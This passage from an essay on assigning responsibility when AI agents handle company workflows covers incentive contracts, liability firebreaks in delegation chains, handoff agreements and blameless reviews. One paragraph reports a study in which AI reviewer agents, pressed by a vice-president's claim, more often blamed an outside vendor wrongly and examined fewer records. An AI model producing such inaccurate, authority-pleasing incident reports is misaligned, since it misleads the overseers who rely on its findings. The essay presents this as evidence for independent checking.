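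The remedy gives every unit a reason to act, but doesn't ensure that the unit that can prevent the error most cheaply is the one that acts. Once treasury has bought its check, the software team has no loss left to avoid, so it has no reason to spend 2,000 dollars on the cheaper rule. The company then pays ten times as much as necessary. If the units don't talk to each other, it may pay for both the check and the rule.

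The charges can also be far larger than a unit can bear. Four full charges for the yen payment would total 19,072,000 dollars. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmström's remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk. A treasurer who fears such a large charge might hold up thousands of correct payments. Rasmusen's alternative is a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member after a bad result. It works in more situations than any other balanced contract, but a company would struggle to justify sparing one department after a loss that several caused.

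Treasury may also be the only unit that knows what its check costs. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) studies teams whose members hold private information. If that information is about how the work produces results, members can reach the best outcome by sharing the proceeds and paying one another bonuses, but if it is about their own costs of effort, they need an outsider to absorb the difference, as head office does here.

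Shared accountability can be useful. Corts (2007) argues that it exposes each worker to more risk but, when people have several tasks, gives managers better measures of performance. If a company judges accounts payable only by how fast it processes invoices, the team may neglect the currency field. A shared target for correct payments would give the team a reason to get that field right.

The proof also assumes that nobody can observe what each member does. A company with good logs can see whether treasury ran its check, so it can order the check and pay the 20,000 dollars from a central budget. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a similar shift in his thinking, from models of pay for performance to a broader view in which firms make extensive use of nonfinancial instruments. Financial charges are more useful for precautions that head office cannot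 see or specify, such as how carefully lawyers review a contract.

### Stopping points for liability

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed another way to concentrate responsibility in February 2026. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, consider a person who gives a task to an agent, which gives part of it to a second agent, and so on. In a long chain, the person cannot realistically audit the last agent. They suggest "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent must do one of two things:

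- accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain
- stop and ask the person for renewed authority

In practice, the agent's operator has to accept the liability, and inside a company the operator is the unit that runs the agent. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to reverse, such as a financial trade.

The company could put a firebreak where accounts payable hands a large invoice to treasury. At that point, accounts payable would either take responsibility for the resulting payment or stop and ask a manager, who would see the empty currency field. The company makes 20,000 payments a month, so it would have to reserve firebreaks for large or unusual ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without thinking.

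A firebreak also needs an operator that can bear the loss. If the legal department accepted liability for the acquisition price, its promise would mean little because its budget could not cover 45 million dollars. In that case, it is better to stop before the valuation begins so that the executive in charge can ask whether the summary covers every contract.

The proposal leaves open what happens to treasury. If accounts payable has accepted the whole loss, treasury has even less reason to check than under equal shares. Tomašev and colleagues partly address this for ordinary delegation, in which each party answers to the one before it and then seeks compensation from the one after it. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) similarly makes an agent liable for violations by the agents it delegates to, which gives it a reason to check their qualifications first. But accounts payable doesn't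 choose or supervise treasury, so the two departments would need an agreement that lets accounts payable recover part of the loss if treasury skips a check it promised to make. None of these proposals comes with evidence from a working company.

### Named owners and handoff agreements

COSO asks companies to give every AI tool or platform a named owner responsible for its objectives, risks and controls. Owners need the authority to make changes as well as accountability for the results. COSO also recommends a "process steward" for workflows that agents coordinate, and a responsibility matrix for prompts, data sources and the rules that transform data.

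COSO recommends that a company tell every dependent team about a change to a transformation rule before it takes effect, and get approval from several departments if the change affects financial reporting. This would have given accounts payable and treasury a chance to object to the change to the currency field. In one of COSO's examples, a delivery company changes its data format and fuel surcharges disappear from a customer's cost reports. The customer then adds a nightly check that compares expected and received fields and alerts a named owner if any are missing.

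Even when every system has a diligent owner, the connections between systems can be left without one, as may have happened with the currency check. A written agreement for each important handoff can assign that responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists identity, capability, data classification, consent and liability as matters for an agreement about agents to cover. *RAILS* (2026) proposes that whenever one agent delegates work to another, both sign a new obligation. An agreement between departments that exchange financial data could contain the following terms.

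| Term | Invoice passed to treasury | Contract findings passed to valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Both agents, their control owners and the software team | The same |
| Permitted use | Paying this supplier for this order | Pricing this acquisition, with restricted access to the contracts |
| Required content | Amount, currency, order number | Every contract, with its debt or "no debt found" |
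| Sender's checks | Amount and currency match the order | Summary matches the findings |
| Receiver's checks | Payment matches the order | Total matches the target's accounts, or someone has explained the difference |
| Missing or conflicting data | Return to accounts payable, with no default | Return to the legal department |
| Changes | Ten days' notice and approval by all parties | The same |
| Records | Shared transaction number, with access for investigators | The same, with full text for authorised staff only |
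| Losses | Which budget pays, up to what limit, and who settles disputes | The same |

The software team has to be a party to the agreement because it can change the handoff without changing either department's agent. Departments of the same company cannot sue each other over the agreement, so a senior manager has to enforce it.

Some evidence suggests that the format itself reduces errors. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains in which one model planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. Structured handoffs with saved records markedly improved accuracy across three benchmarks. The benchmarks were not financial tasks, and the study didn't test whether an agreement between departments changes how people behave.

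### Blameless reviews and the duty to answer

Any rule that makes a unit pay gives its staff a reason to hide mistakes. Charging every unit the full loss makes this worse, because all four departments would then benefit from keeping quiet. Logs don't remove the problem, because a log may show that the software team made the currency field optional, but the engineer who did it knows why and may know which other fields have the same weakness.

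An engineer who expects punishment has good reason to leave out the details that would explain a failure, so many software companies hold blameless reviews. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy describes asking engineers to explain in detail, without fear of punishment, what they did, expected and assumed.

The best-known evidence comes from hospitals and aviation. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected medication errors in those with better leadership. She attributed the higher rates to nurses being more willing to report mistakes, not to their making more. Eight units are a small sample, and the study doesn't prove that fear caused the difference.

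In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety group, reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The law introduced confidentiality and immunity together, so their effects are hard to separate. The additional reports gave investigators more cases to learn from, but they don't prove that flying became safer.

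A senior manager's claim can distort a review even when the reviewers are AI agents with no careers to protect. Ma and colleagues had AI agents investigate an incident that had an internal cause but had been wrongly blamed on an outside vendor. The vendor was blamed in 1.7 percent of reports when the claim came from an intern, and in 20 percent when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. The reviewers also opened fewer records in the vice-president's case. When the researchers had reports independently checked against the evidence before they became official, none of 20 new reports blamed the vendor. A company should likewise have someone outside the affected departments check the findings, especially if a senior manager has already assigned blame.

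The obvious objection to a blameless review is that it lets everyone escape punishment. Rasmusen's paper opens with Mark Twain, who believed that French railways had few accidents because someone was always punished for them, and who mocked juries for finding that the officers were not to blame. Sanctions can also encourage learning. Cranefield and Oren cite the view that possible punishment motivates organisations to look for better ways of working, but they also cite research finding that accountability makes people more cautious about change.

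But punishment is only one of four remedies that Cranefield and Oren describe. The others are correcting the error, compensating for the harm and guaranteeing that the error won't happen again. A blameless review gives up only punishment, and the company can limit that exemption to honest mistakes. Danish controllers could still face a penalty for failing to report an incident. A company could similarly punish anyone who conceals an error, deliberately bypasses a control or ignores an agreed repair. The company could also charge a department less for errors the department reports than for errors someone else discovers.

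After the yen payment, the engineer who made the currency field optional could explain the decision without risking a penalty. The software team would then have 30 days to make the orchestration layer hold doubtful payments, and the owner of the purchase-to-payment process would have to show the finance chief that the new rule works. If the team missed the deadline without a good reason, its manager would be accountable for the next payment in the wrong currency.
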